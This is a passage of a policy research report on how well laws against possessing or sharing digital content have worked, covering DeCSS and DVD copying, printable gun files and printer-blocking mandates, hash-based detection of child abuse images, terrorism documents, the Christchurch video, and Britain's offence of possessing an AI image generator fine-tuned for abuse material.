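Multiplying by 256² adds two empty bytes to the end of the file, and adding 2083 fills them in. The decompression software ignores the extra bytes, so anyone who has the number can recover the code. Mathematicians collect large primes, so people had a reason unrelated to DVDs to publish the number.

USENIX's 2002 lecture slides, *Other DeCSS Issues*, suggested that the shirts and the gallery would all violate the act under the reasoning in Corley's case. These versions were mostly a protest, and probably few people typed in the program from a shirt. But they had nothing in common that a simple filter could look for, and a list of banned hashes would have missed them all.

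The website counts show that DeCSS was still available after the courts intervened, but not how much the orders reduced the supply. Corley's 500 links and the later list of 200 addresses may have included dead sites, so the difference between them doesn't show that the ruling cut the supply by more than half. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people downloaded the program or gave it up because of the orders.

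### The companies that stopped selling

The studios did much better against companies. 321 Studios sold the DVD-copying programs DVD Copy Plus and DVD X Copy. On February 19, 2004, a federal judge in California rejected its argument that customers had a right to make backups and found that the products violated section 1201, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2004). The company soon told the court that the resulting sales ban had forced it to lay off staff, Stanford CIS (2004) reported.

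321 Studios closed that August because it could no longer afford to operate, according to Metz (2004), in *DVD XCopy Maker Shuts Doors*. It then settled with the studios and agreed to stop selling its DVD-copying software worldwide, according to an Associated Press story carried by News On 6 (2004). The video game industry had also been fighting the company, so the DVD ruling may not have been the only cause of the closure. A legal commentary, *US court rules 321 Studios DVD duplication software contravenes DMCA*, warned that the studios' victory might have little practical effect because the CSS keys and method were widely available online.

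RealNetworks, an established media software company, was even less able to resist court orders. It paid about $30,000 for a CSS licence, then in September 2008 launched RealDVD, which saved films to a hard drive. The studios sued at once, and a judge halted distribution on October 3, according to *RealNetworks, Inc. v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009). The judge extended the ban in August 2009, and RealNetworks settled in 2010 and gave up the product. RealDVD kept its copies locked to prevent further sharing, according to Manifest Technology. The courts still blocked it, while free programs that removed the protection altogether stayed online.

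Courts could stop suppliers whom they could identify and who had something to lose. Almost every company fits that description, and so did some individuals. Corley removed DeCSS from his website when Kaplan told him to. The developer of DVD Decrypter, a popular free program, gave it up in 2005 after a legal demand from a copy-protection company, though other people kept the last version online. Stopping 321 Studios also ended sales of its product, but anyone who already had a copy of DeCSS could take over as its supplier.

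### DVD-decrypting code today

DeCSS is obsolete, but its successors are easy to get. VideoLAN, which makes the free video player VLC, publishes a decryption library called libdvdcss and released version 1.6.0 on July 29, 2026. Some versions of Linux leave the library out for legal reasons, so their users have to install it separately. This is a small obstacle for people who know what to look for, but it may well deter others.

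In 1999, DVD CCA warned that the piracy DeCSS made possible would be fatal to the DVD format. The prediction was wrong. The studios took in about $12.5 billion from selling DVDs in 2007, though they might have earned more if DeCSS had never existed.

In 2007 the industry tried again to stop people sharing a way to unlock its discs, this time the newer high-definition discs encrypted with a system called AACS. Someone had published a key that unlocked the films, a number usually written with only 32 characters, and the licensing body sent legal demands to websites that displayed it. On May 1 the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts that contained the number, but users posted it so many times that the site gave up the same day. AACS let the licensing body change the key on future discs, which no court order could have done. The licensing body changed it that month, but people had published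 the replacement key before June.

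## Have laws against printable gun files kept people from getting or using them?

Laws against printable gun files have pushed the best-known publisher into checking its customers, but copies of the files have stayed in circulation since 2013. It is much harder to tell how many people the laws have deterred from downloading a file or printing a gun.

A 3D printer builds a solid object, often out of melted plastic, from a digital design. Police sometimes come across the guns or gun parts that people make with gun files, whereas anyone else was unlikely to notice a film that someone had saved to a hard drive by running DeCSS at home. Homemade guns without serial numbers are known as ghost guns, and they include guns assembled from kits as well as printed ones.

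### Defense Distributed and the Liberator

Cody Wilson, then a law student, helped found the Texas company Defense Distributed in 2012. In early May 2013, the company posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The press reported about 100,000 downloads in two days. The State Department then told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them was an unlicensed arms export. It relied on the same export rules it had applied to PGP. Defense Distributed complied, but others had already put copies on file-sharing sites.

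The company sued in 2015 but failed to get an order letting it post the files during the case. In the summer of 2018, the government settled, giving the company nearly everything it wanted. The State Department agreed to let anyone publish the files and to pay about $40,000 of the company's legal costs.

The files went back up on July 27, 2018, but stayed up for only a few days. A group of states sued in Seattle, and on July 31 Judge Robert Lasnik temporarily blocked the State Department's permission to post them. He extended the block in August. Lasnik pointed out that the export rules kept the files off the open internet but did not stop anyone from mailing them within the US.

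New Jersey's attorney general had meanwhile threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing files for the state's residents by August 1. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards (Krause, 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). The lawsuit and the threat therefore changed how the company delivered the files, but customers could still get them.

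In January 2020 the government announced that it was moving most civilian guns from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, as it had done with encryption in 1996. Under Commerce's rules, posting a file online still requires a licence if a printer can use it directly to make a frame or receiver, the part that US law treats as the gun itself. The states won an injunction that kept gun files under the State Department until an appeals court lifted it in April 2021.

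Defense Distributed resumed publishing on its website in 2020 and now screens its visitors, according to Krause. It sends the files by encrypted transfer and refuses people outside the US and anyone in New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence. New Jersey's statute has a slightly different requirement, that the recipient be registered or licensed as a manufacturer under state law, but most hobbyists in the state would meet neither.

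Defense Distributed is easy to find, as the makers of DVD-copying software were. But many newer designs come from loose online groups, whose members often use pseudonyms and don't check who downloads them. New Jersey residents whom Defense Distributed turns away can look for the same file elsewhere, though some will presumably give up.

### What the offences cover

Legislatures have disagreed about which act to punish, and even more about what the accused must have been planning.

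| Place | Act | Purpose or knowledge | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Sending a file to someone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer | The text does not mention any plan to make a gun | 5 years when enacted |
| New South Wales | Possessing a file | None, but the accused can escape by proving a defence | 14 years |
| Canada | Possessing or accessing a file | For the purpose of illegal manufacture or trafficking | 10 years |
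| Canada | Distributing a file | Knowing that it is intended for illegal manufacture or trafficking | 10 years |
| United Kingdom | Possessing or supplying a file | Grounds to suspect that somebody will use it in serious crime | 5 years |
| New York | Possessing a file | Intending to make a gun illegally or to pass the file to certain people | 364 days |

New Jersey passed its law in November 2018, a few months after the attorney general's letter. It bans distributing computer-aided design files and other code that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or a component. The ban covers distribution "by any means, including the Internet", so a sender in Texas can break it. A New Jersey resident who already has the files may keep them. The statute separately makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun, which is close to a ban on using the files. The law survived a free-speech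 challenge from Defense Distributed in February 2026.

New South Wales had already gone much further. Its *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015* made it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine, which cuts a part out of solid material. Possession includes controlling a copy on somebody else's computer, even one outside the state, so the law covers files kept in cloud storage. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused wanted to print anything.

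The defences in the New South Wales act are fairly narrow. The accused must prove either that they did not know they had the blueprint and could not reasonably have been expected to know, or that it arrived unsolicited and they took reasonable steps to get rid of it once they realised what it was. Work that helps law enforcement or the courts is exempt, as is research that the attorney general has approved in writing. Someone who downloads a blueprint out of curiosity and never opens it again has no obvious defence.

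The 14-year maximum is surprisingly high compared with those for some of the state's other gun offences. Making an ordinary firearm without a licence carries up to 10 years, and possessing one carries up to 5, according to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences*, a guide for judges. In theory, a person could get a longer sentence for having the file than for making an ordinary gun. Making a pistol or prohibited firearm, however, carries up to 20 years.

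Canada's offence, which dates from December 2023, covers accessing a file as well as possessing it, so reading one on a website without saving a copy could be enough. But the *Criminal Code* ties the offence to "the purpose of manufacturing or trafficking" a gun illegally. This could conceivably mean the purpose of the data, but the person's purpose makes more sense because a printer can't traffic in guns. On that reading, a journalist who downloads a file to write about it commits no crime.

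Britain's Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 created offences involving articles for use in serious crime. These articles include templates for printable guns, pill presses and hidden compartments in vehicles. Possessing a template is a crime when the circumstances point towards serious crime, so possession can still be innocent. Preet Kaur Gill, a Labour MP, sought a more direct ban. The UK Parliament's *Firearms (3D Printing) Bill* describes her private member's bill as creating an offence of possessing a blueprint, and the bill's title doesn't mention serious crime.

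New York's file offences are the newest, and took effect on August 25, 2026, according to the New York State Assembly (2026). The text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10* punishes distributing the files to anyone who lacks both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, unless the distributor reasonably believes that the recipient will not use them illegally. Both offences are class A misdemeanours, the state's most serious class of misdemeanour. In April, EFF's *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026) opposed an earlier plan for felony charges, arguing that they would discourage people doing legal work without keeping files from lawbreakers. It added that Colorado had dropped a similar proposal over free-speech concerns.

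### Who gets prosecuted

Prosecutions for a gun file alone appear to be rare. In most publicly known cases, police were already looking for a gun or gun parts.

The closest thing to a case based only on a file comes from New South Wales. In 2021 a counter-terrorism team charged a 26-year-old man from the city of Orange with possessing a digital blueprint, which it said was on his phone. The Australian Federal Police's *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms* (2021) lists no other charge. But officers were already investigating gun components that an alleged supporter of violent extremism had imported when they searched the man's home or belongings under a warrant.

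In January 2026, a Canadian court sentenced Joseph Wayne Bowser of Nova Scotia to six years in prison in a case that began with a seizure by the border agency, according to CSCB's *CBSA seizure leads to six-year jail sentence for Nova Scotia man*. The court convicted him of three counts of weapons trafficking by manufacturing, one count of possessing gun data and several other offences. The data charge probably accounts for little of the sentence, since making the guns was a serious crime on its own.

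Before the file offence existed, Canadian prosecutors could already convict people who printed guns. Border officers opened a shipment labelled as furniture brackets and found parts for a printed pistol, according to NetNewsLedger's *CBSA investigation leads to jail time for firearms offences*. In December 2021 they searched the home of a man named Buhler and seized two printed pistols, a printer and his digital devices. He pleaded guilty in 2022 to making and possessing firearms without authorisation.

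Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Sydney Man Faces Prison over 3D Printed Replica Firearms* describes an early New South Wales case against a man who had printed replica guns, including a rifle from the video game *Halo*. The prosecutor doubted that he was making them purely for the love of it. Again, the case concerned objects as well as designs.

The Judicial Commission of NSW cites dozens of court decisions on other gun offences but none on blueprints. This suggests that few blueprint cases have reached the higher courts, although there may have been convictions in the lower ones. A magistrate tries the offence unless the prosecutor chooses otherwise, and can impose at most two years in prison for it. The 14-year maximum is therefore a poor guide to the sentence an ordinary defendant should expect.

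Police find people who have printed guns through online monitoring, suspicious purchases, search warrants and tip-offs, according to *3D Printed Guns in NSW*, a guide for potential clients by the law firm O'Brien Solicitors. The firm thinks a significant number of cases begin with a tip-off from a relative, former partner or housemate. It gives no figures, but this is plausible because people who live with someone are well placed to notice a gun. Britain's National Crime Agency has also asked universities, schools and libraries to watch what people do with their 3D printers, according to *Campus Alert*.

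None of these methods works well against a person who downloads a file and leaves it on a drive, because that person orders no parts and has nothing a housemate could see. The file offences are more useful once police have a suspect. Prosecutors can add a charge, and police can arrest someone who has the designs but hasn't printed anything. If the man in Orange was planning to make a gun, the offence may have allowed police to stop him early, which is a benefit even if hardly anyone else faces the same charge.

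New Jersey's law against distributing printable gun files has visibly affected Defense Distributed without a prosecution. There is no comparable evidence that it has affected anonymous uploaders.

### Counting printed guns

If these laws worked well, police should eventually recover fewer printed guns than they otherwise would, but the best-known American figures don't list printed guns separately.

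Police reported to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press article, notes that the Justice Department report with these numbers did not specify how many came from 3D printers. Many privately made guns came from kits, which require no printing. Police also became better at recognising and reporting these guns, so the roughly 17-fold rise overstates the growth in their use by an unknown amount.

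Police in about 20 American cities recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws. Printed guns were still a very small share of the guns that police seized.

The increase doesn't show that file laws are ineffective. Most states had no such law during those years, and a file law in New Jersey would be unlikely to reduce printing in Texas. Printers also became cheaper and better, and the designs improved. Printed guns might have spread even faster in New Jersey without its law.

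In California, by contrast, the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025, to 37% below its 2021 level, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Most of that decline came before 2025, as the 2024 total was already about 24% below the 2021 level.

This does not show that controlling files works either. The figures combine printed guns with kit guns, and in 2022 the federal government began treating many kits as firearms, requiring serial numbers and background checks, so kit guns could have declined while printed ones increased. Gun crime in California was falling too, with 19% fewer firearm homicides in 2025 than in 2024. One of the state's main measures also came too late to explain the trend. The California Department of Justice (2025) announced a new crime of facilitating unlawful gun manufacture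 and changes to the rules on distributing gun code, but these took effect only in 2026.

A fair test would compare how many printed guns police recover in states with and without a file law, before and after the law took effect, and would adjust for how carefully each police force looks for them. It would still miss guns that never reach the police, such as those kept at home for years. Recoveries are an even worse guide to how many people have the files, because most people who download a gun design may never print it.

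### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California have recently tried a different approach, making the printer check the file. News From The States listed six states that tightened their laws on printed or unserialised guns in 2026, and only New York targeted the printers. California followed in September.

New York's governor signed the 3D printer requirement on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "blocking technology" as a measure that keeps a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has examined and cleared the file. The check therefore applies to every print, including a toy or a replacement oven knob. The definition of a printer also covers machines that carve objects out of existing material.

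The algorithm would compare each new design with a library of known gun parts. Hashes would miss even a slightly altered design, so software can measure the design's shape, including its dimensions and other structural features, and reject anything that closely resembles a part in the library. Lieb reported that an engineer compared this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo. New York lets a state agency build the library, add scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers under safeguards against leaks.

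The check can miss a gun part or block something harmless. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that criminals would alter their designs or take them to another machine. His association supports the legislation anyway, and he called it "more of a political statement than anything else". Rory Mir of EFF warned that a pipe might look like a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hook like a device that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. Mir also worried about privacy if the printer sends people's designs to a cloud service for checking.

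A check for gun parts could easily produce more false alarms than real detections, because gun parts make up so few of the things people print. Suppose people send a million designs to their printers, and 100 of them are gun parts. A check that catches 90% of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 90 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. These numbers are invented, but a check would need to be extremely accurate to avoid blocking more harmless objects than gun parts. A stricter check would catch more altered gun designs but also block more harmless objects.

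Experts disagree about whether an acceptable check is possible. An employee of Physna, which makes software for searching 3D shapes, told Lieb that the technology was mature and ready to use. Stevenson (2026), who writes about the printing industry, maintained in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* that it could never work. Stevenson's example was a hand drill, which is shaped a bit like a pistol. If the software lets drills through, gun designers can make their guns look like drills. Neither source is neutral, since Physna has a product to sell and Stevenson opposes the laws. Software can certainly search for similar shapes, but recognising a part whose designer is trying to disguise it is much harder.

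New York's legislature gave a working group a year from its first meeting to recommend standards for blocking technology. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules. Otherwise the rules are due within nine months, and the ban on selling 3D printers without the technology begins a year after that. The ban could realistically start in 2029.

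The ban applies to anyone who sells or delivers a printer in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). Buyers with both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence can get permission to buy an unrestricted machine. The attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A civil penalty of $5,000 per product applies to a "gun industry member", which may not include an ordinary electronics shop.

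California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 26, 2026, may never take effect. Its blocking requirement depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to publish its own requirements. The sales ban starts a year later. If ASTM has not published a standard by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking.

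Even if an adequate standard exists when the department first checks for one, the ban might not begin until mid-2030. Stevenson expects ASTM never to issue a standard and considers the law effectively dead. Stevenson opposes the law, but ASTM has no obligation to write the standard, and the legislature could have set a fixed start date but didn't.

According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee, the June version of the bill would have required manufacturers to vouch for each model by March 2029 and made it a crime to knowingly disable the block. The final text is less strict and doesn't include that crime. The New York sections that set up the blocking requirement don't penalise owners for removing the block either, though the working group must suggest safeguards against circumvention. An owner could therefore replace the printer's software to get around the block without breaking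 these rules, but printing an illegal gun would still be a crime.

People who already own a 3D printer can keep using it. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, noted that California exempts existing machines, though the wording of the sales ban seems to cover reselling them. There were already more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide by Decker's estimate, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. A law that required new graphics cards to refuse a banned AI model would have the same gap, because people could run the model on cards they already owned.

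## How do police enforce possession offences for illegal digital content?

British courts convict thousands of people a year of offences involving child sexual abuse images. Police find many of the people who possess these images because an online service recognised a file and reported the account. No comparable system exists for gun files.

Knowingly possessing such an image is a federal crime in the US, with a maximum sentence of 10 years for a first offence, or 20 if the child is under 12. The Supreme Court allows this even though *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects people who keep other obscene material at home. In England and Wales, possession carries up to five years and "making" an image up to 10. English courts treat downloading an image as making one because it creates a new copy, so someone who only collects images for themselves can face the more serious charge.

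### Recognising an image

A company can hash every file its users upload and check the results against a list of hashes of known abuse images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, shares such a list with companies that want it. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to more than 12.1 million hashes.

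An exact hash matches only identical files, so a match is practically conclusive, but changing a single pixel prevents one. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like. In one simple version, software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It compares each square with its neighbour to the right and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a 64-bit hash. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. A resized copy might differ from the original in two or three positions, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, is a more elaborate system based on the same general idea.

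Somebody has to decide how many differences still count as a match. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. Heavy cropping or mirroring can stop many perceptual hashes from matching, and neither kind of hash can match a picture that no reviewer has seen. Some companies also use AI classifiers to look for new abuse images, but these make more mistakes.

### From a report to a search warrant

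American companies must report apparent abuse images to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of them, but federal law doesn't require companies to search for them. This is partly because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches. If the government ordered companies to scan private files, a court might treat the scans as government searches without a warrant. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company reported because of a hash match, if no one at the company had opened it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police do need a warrant. Other circuits have allowed police to open such files without one.

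A useful report contains the file, the account details, and the IP address and time of the upload. NCMEC works out where the user probably was and refers the report to police there. The police then ask the internet provider which customer had that address at that time. This can fail if the provider has already deleted its records, or if a mobile network had many customers sharing one address. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence had happened.

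If the provider can name the customer, officers take the report and the customer record to a judge or magistrate and apply for a warrant to search the customer's home. The customer may not be the person who uploaded the file, so officers often seize the phones, computers and drives of several people in the household.

Examiners then compare the files on those devices with police hash lists. They also look for evidence of who used each device and what that person knew, such as search terms, folder names, chat messages and login times. A picture in a folder that someone created and named is much better evidence than one in a browser's cache, where the browser saves parts of web pages automatically.

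English law gives people accused of possession three defences: that they had a legitimate reason, that they had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that it arrived unrequested and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. American law has a defence for someone with fewer than three images who promptly destroys them or reports them to the police.

Deleting a file can also end possession. In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal in London held that people no longer possess deleted images that they cannot retrieve. Whether they can retrieve them depends partly on their skills and software. Prosecutors may still be able to use traces of the download to prove that the person made the image.

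A locked device can stop the examination. British police can serve a notice demanding the password, and refusing to comply in a child indecency case carries up to five years in prison. American courts disagree about whether the right against self-incrimination protects people from having to reveal their passwords.

### Reports, arrests and convictions

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, over 99% of them from companies. NCMEC traced 77% of the reports to users outside the US and just over 2 million to users inside the country.

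The United States has no complete count of the arrests and convictions that follow. The Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, a federally funded network of police units, reported about 12,600 arrests in fiscal year 2024, including some that did not begin with a CyberTipline report. Federal courts sentence roughly 1,400 people a year for child pornography offences, and state courts handle many more cases.

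The technology news site Techdirt quoted estimates from *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) that between 5% and 7.6% of US reports lead to arrests. These percentages cannot apply to all 2 million American reports from 2025, because even 5% would mean 100,000 arrests, about eight times the number task forces reported in 2024. The true share is probably much lower, although several reports can concern the same person. Part of the problem is that officers have trouble telling which reports to investigate first, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*.

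In Britain, online platforms' referrals to the National Crime Agency reached almost 100,000 in 2025, four times as many as six years earlier. Police across the UK arrest about 1,000 suspected child sex offenders a month, though not all because of a referral. In one week of January 2026, officers arrested 252 people and charged 118, and courts sentenced 35, according to the National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*. The 35 people sentenced were probably not among the 252 arrested that week, since cases take months.

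The best conviction figures cover England and Wales. The CSA Centre's *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (2026), a review of official data, reports that prosecutors took 4,502 people to court for image offences in 2024 and courts convicted 3,849. Only 315 of the prosecutions were for simple possession of an indecent photograph, while 4,124 were for taking, making or distributing one, a category that includes downloading.

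About 16% of police investigations into image offences ended in a charge or summons in 2024/25, up from 14% three years earlier. The category includes some obscene material that doesn't involve children. It also includes cases of teenagers sharing pictures of themselves or each other, and police often decide not to charge them.

In 2024, 19% of people convicted of image offences went straight to prison, 47% received a suspended sentence and 29% a community sentence. Prison terms averaged just over a year. But people convicted usually also have to register with the police as sex offenders, often for years, and may lose their jobs and families. The prison figures therefore understate the expected penalty.

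### Unlocking devices at the border

British customs officers could already make travellers hand over a phone but not unlock it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives officers the power to make travellers unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains child sexual abuse material. The power applies to people entering or leaving the UK.

An officer then scans the device for files in the Child Abuse Image Database, a collection of millions of unique files from British police investigations. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the scan takes about 15 seconds. It doesn't copy anything from the device, and a match alerts the officer without showing the image.

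The scan recognises only known material, so it would miss an image the traveller had just made. It would also miss anything they had left at home. A traveller who refuses without reasonable cause to unlock the device commits a crime, and officers can then seize the device and download everything on it. This examination is slower but can also find new images.

In trials with volunteers, over 80% of the people asked let officers examine their devices. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70% of them produced useful intelligence, a third of which was relevant to child protection. The sample was small and the factsheet doesn't explain how officers chose whom to ask, so the 70% figure can't be generalised to ordinary travellers.

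### Documents useful to terrorists

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such information online without saving it, and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15.

In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords required proof that the accused had the document and knew what kind of information it contained. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the accused was planning an attack. The information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes everyday items such as timetables, even though a terrorist might use one.

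If the accused offers a reasonable excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Reasonable excuses include journalism, academic research, and neither knowing nor having reason to believe that the document contained such information. In *R v G*, the House of Lords held that a mentally ill prisoner who had collected material on explosives to annoy the prison staff did not have a reasonable excuse.

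There are at most a few dozen prosecutions a year under section 58, compared with thousands for abuse images. In 2021 a judge gave a suspended sentence to Ben John, a student who had downloaded bomb-making instructions and a large amount of far-right material, and told him to read Jane Austen and Dickens. The Court of Appeal found this too lenient and sent him to prison for two years. The authorities had already identified John as a possible extremist before police found the files.

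### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand's Chief Censor soon classified the video as objectionable, which makes it illegal to possess or share. The censor's office can exempt experts, academics and reporters, according to the Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attacks classification information* (2019).

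Distributing an objectionable publication carries up to 14 years in prison, and possessing one up to 10. These penalties apply only if the accused knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the publication was objectionable. The High Court of New Zealand (2021) applied the "reasonable cause to believe" test in a case about Islamic State songs. A lesser possession offence requires no such knowledge but is punishable only by a fine.

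By August 21, 2019, police had brought 35 charges over the Christchurch video, according to RNZ's *Charges laid in 35 cases over sharing of video* (2019). These led to 14 prosecutions, 10 referrals to the Youth Court and nine warnings, and police withdrew the other two. Nobody seems to have a later total. When asked in 2025, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice replied that finding out would mean searching individual court files (*Official Information Act request*, 2025).

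Philip Arps received one of the best-known sentences, 21 months in prison. He had sent the video to about 30 people the day after the attack and asked someone else to add crosshairs and a count of the dead. In *R v Philip Neville Arps*, Judge O'Driscoll (2019) called his actions cruel and in effect a hate crime. The judge treated the fact that Arps sent the video before the censor ruled on it as a mitigating factor, but it wasn't a defence, because the law defines objectionable material by its content. Arps appealed, partly on freedom of expression grounds, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, according to Scoop's *Arps v New Zealand Police* (2019).

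David Noble drew police attention by offering the mosque attack video on Facebook to anyone who wanted it. He sent a link to eight people, and police searched his home and charged him with possession. His sentence of about 22 months also covered 2.2 kg of cannabis that police found (Otago Daily Times, *Man jailed for sharing footage of mosque terror attack*).

A 2025 trial in Dunedin depended much more on what the defendant knew. A government employee had emailed three segments of the video from his work phone to his personal phone. He argued that he had them for work, didn't know they were objectionable and didn't realise his personal phone had saved them. No metadata showed whether he had opened them. But they were in his phone's gallery next to videos of his family, and the judge found it "entirely implausible" that he had missed the publicity about the ban. The judge found him guilty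 but did not enter a conviction that day, according to RNZ's *Government employee found guilty of possessing mosque shooting videos* (2025).

### The conditions that make enforcement possible

The European Union unintentionally tested how much the detection of abuse images depends on scanning by messaging services. In December 2020, EU privacy rules began to prohibit these services from scanning for such images, and reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again. The amount of abuse material is very unlikely to have fallen that much, so most of the missing reports were probably cases that companies would otherwise have detected. The exemption expired on April 3, 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

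Scanning also depends on a few large companies. Five of them sent more than 75% of the industry's reports to NCMEC in 2025. These companies cannot scan end-to-end encrypted messages on their servers, because only the sender and the recipient can read them.

Enforcement is easier when files stay the same, but it can still work when they are altered somewhat. Facebook reported removing 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload and the other 300,000 afterwards. It found more than 800 visibly different versions. Abuse images and videos also recur often. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in NCMEC's files more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

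People who exchange images repeatedly give the authorities many chances to catch them. If each upload has a 1% chance of leading to a report, independently of the others, someone who uploads 200 files has an 87% chance of at least one report. This effect is hard to test with real cases, because people who never share anything rarely appear in the data. But it would matter a great deal for a ban on model weights, since a user can download a model once and run it for years without sending it to anybody.

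Public support probably matters less as a source of tips than one might expect. Members of the public sent NCMEC about 170,000 reports in 2025, less than 1% of the total. Support also helps because companies scan voluntarily and would find this harder to justify if their customers objected. In a 2026 poll, 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). This suggests support for regulating the tools, but the question was not about searching private devices. Opinion on the Christchurch video was more divided. When Noble offered it on Facebook, some people abused him and others asked for a copy.

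Abuse images are illegal in most countries, so governments have good reason to help one another. NCMEC sends reports to police in 170 countries and territories. Britain relies heavily on this system because many of the platforms its residents use are American. The Christchurch video, by contrast, was legal to possess in the US. When New Zealand police asked the American forum Kiwi Farms for information about users who had posted about the attack, its owner refused.

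### How much material remains

Even with these advantages, police have not come close to eliminating abuse images. The National Crime Agency estimates that up to 840,000 adults in the UK pose a sexual risk to children. About 12,000 arrests a year would be 1.4% of that number. Someone who actively collects images may be considerably more likely to be arrested, because the 840,000 presumably include people who have never had an abuse image.

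Recorded image offences also rose 8% in the year to March 2025, to 36,775 across 41 British police forces, according to NSPCC's *We’re calling for tech companies to block child sexual abuse images*. This rise can reflect better detection as well as more offending. None of these figures measures how many people the law deters, and the material might well be far more common if it were legal.

AI-generated images are increasing faster. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed, identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The IWF also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, more than 260 times as many as in 2024. These figures include only what its analysts found, so they understate the total, and they may be rising partly because the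 analysts are looking harder.

The largest American figure is the 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI that NCMEC received in 2025, but it calls for more caution. More than 1.1 million of them came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data, and those reports had no usable information about any offender. Of the rest, more than 182,000 involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse images.

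A newly generated image isn't on any hash list. Someone who makes images with a self-hosted model also doesn't need to get them from anyone else, so there may be no upload for a company to report. Britain's new offence of possessing an image generator gives police another charge to bring when they find one, but they would usually have to search the device first.

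## Which laws and proposals already restrict holding or running an AI model?

Very few laws make it a crime to keep or run an AI model at home. Britain has passed one, which covers models made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. The US government has restricted exports, ordered one company to cut off access to two of its models, and threatened Chinese developers with sanctions. But as of early December 2026, no federal law stopped an American from running a downloaded model for lawful purposes.

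### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it illegal in Britain to have an AI model that someone has fine-tuned to generate abuse images. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It was already illegal to make, have or share the images themselves, even if AI had generated them, but it was legal to have a model fine-tuned to generate them. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders were fine-tuning ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. The IWF found a web page with links to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

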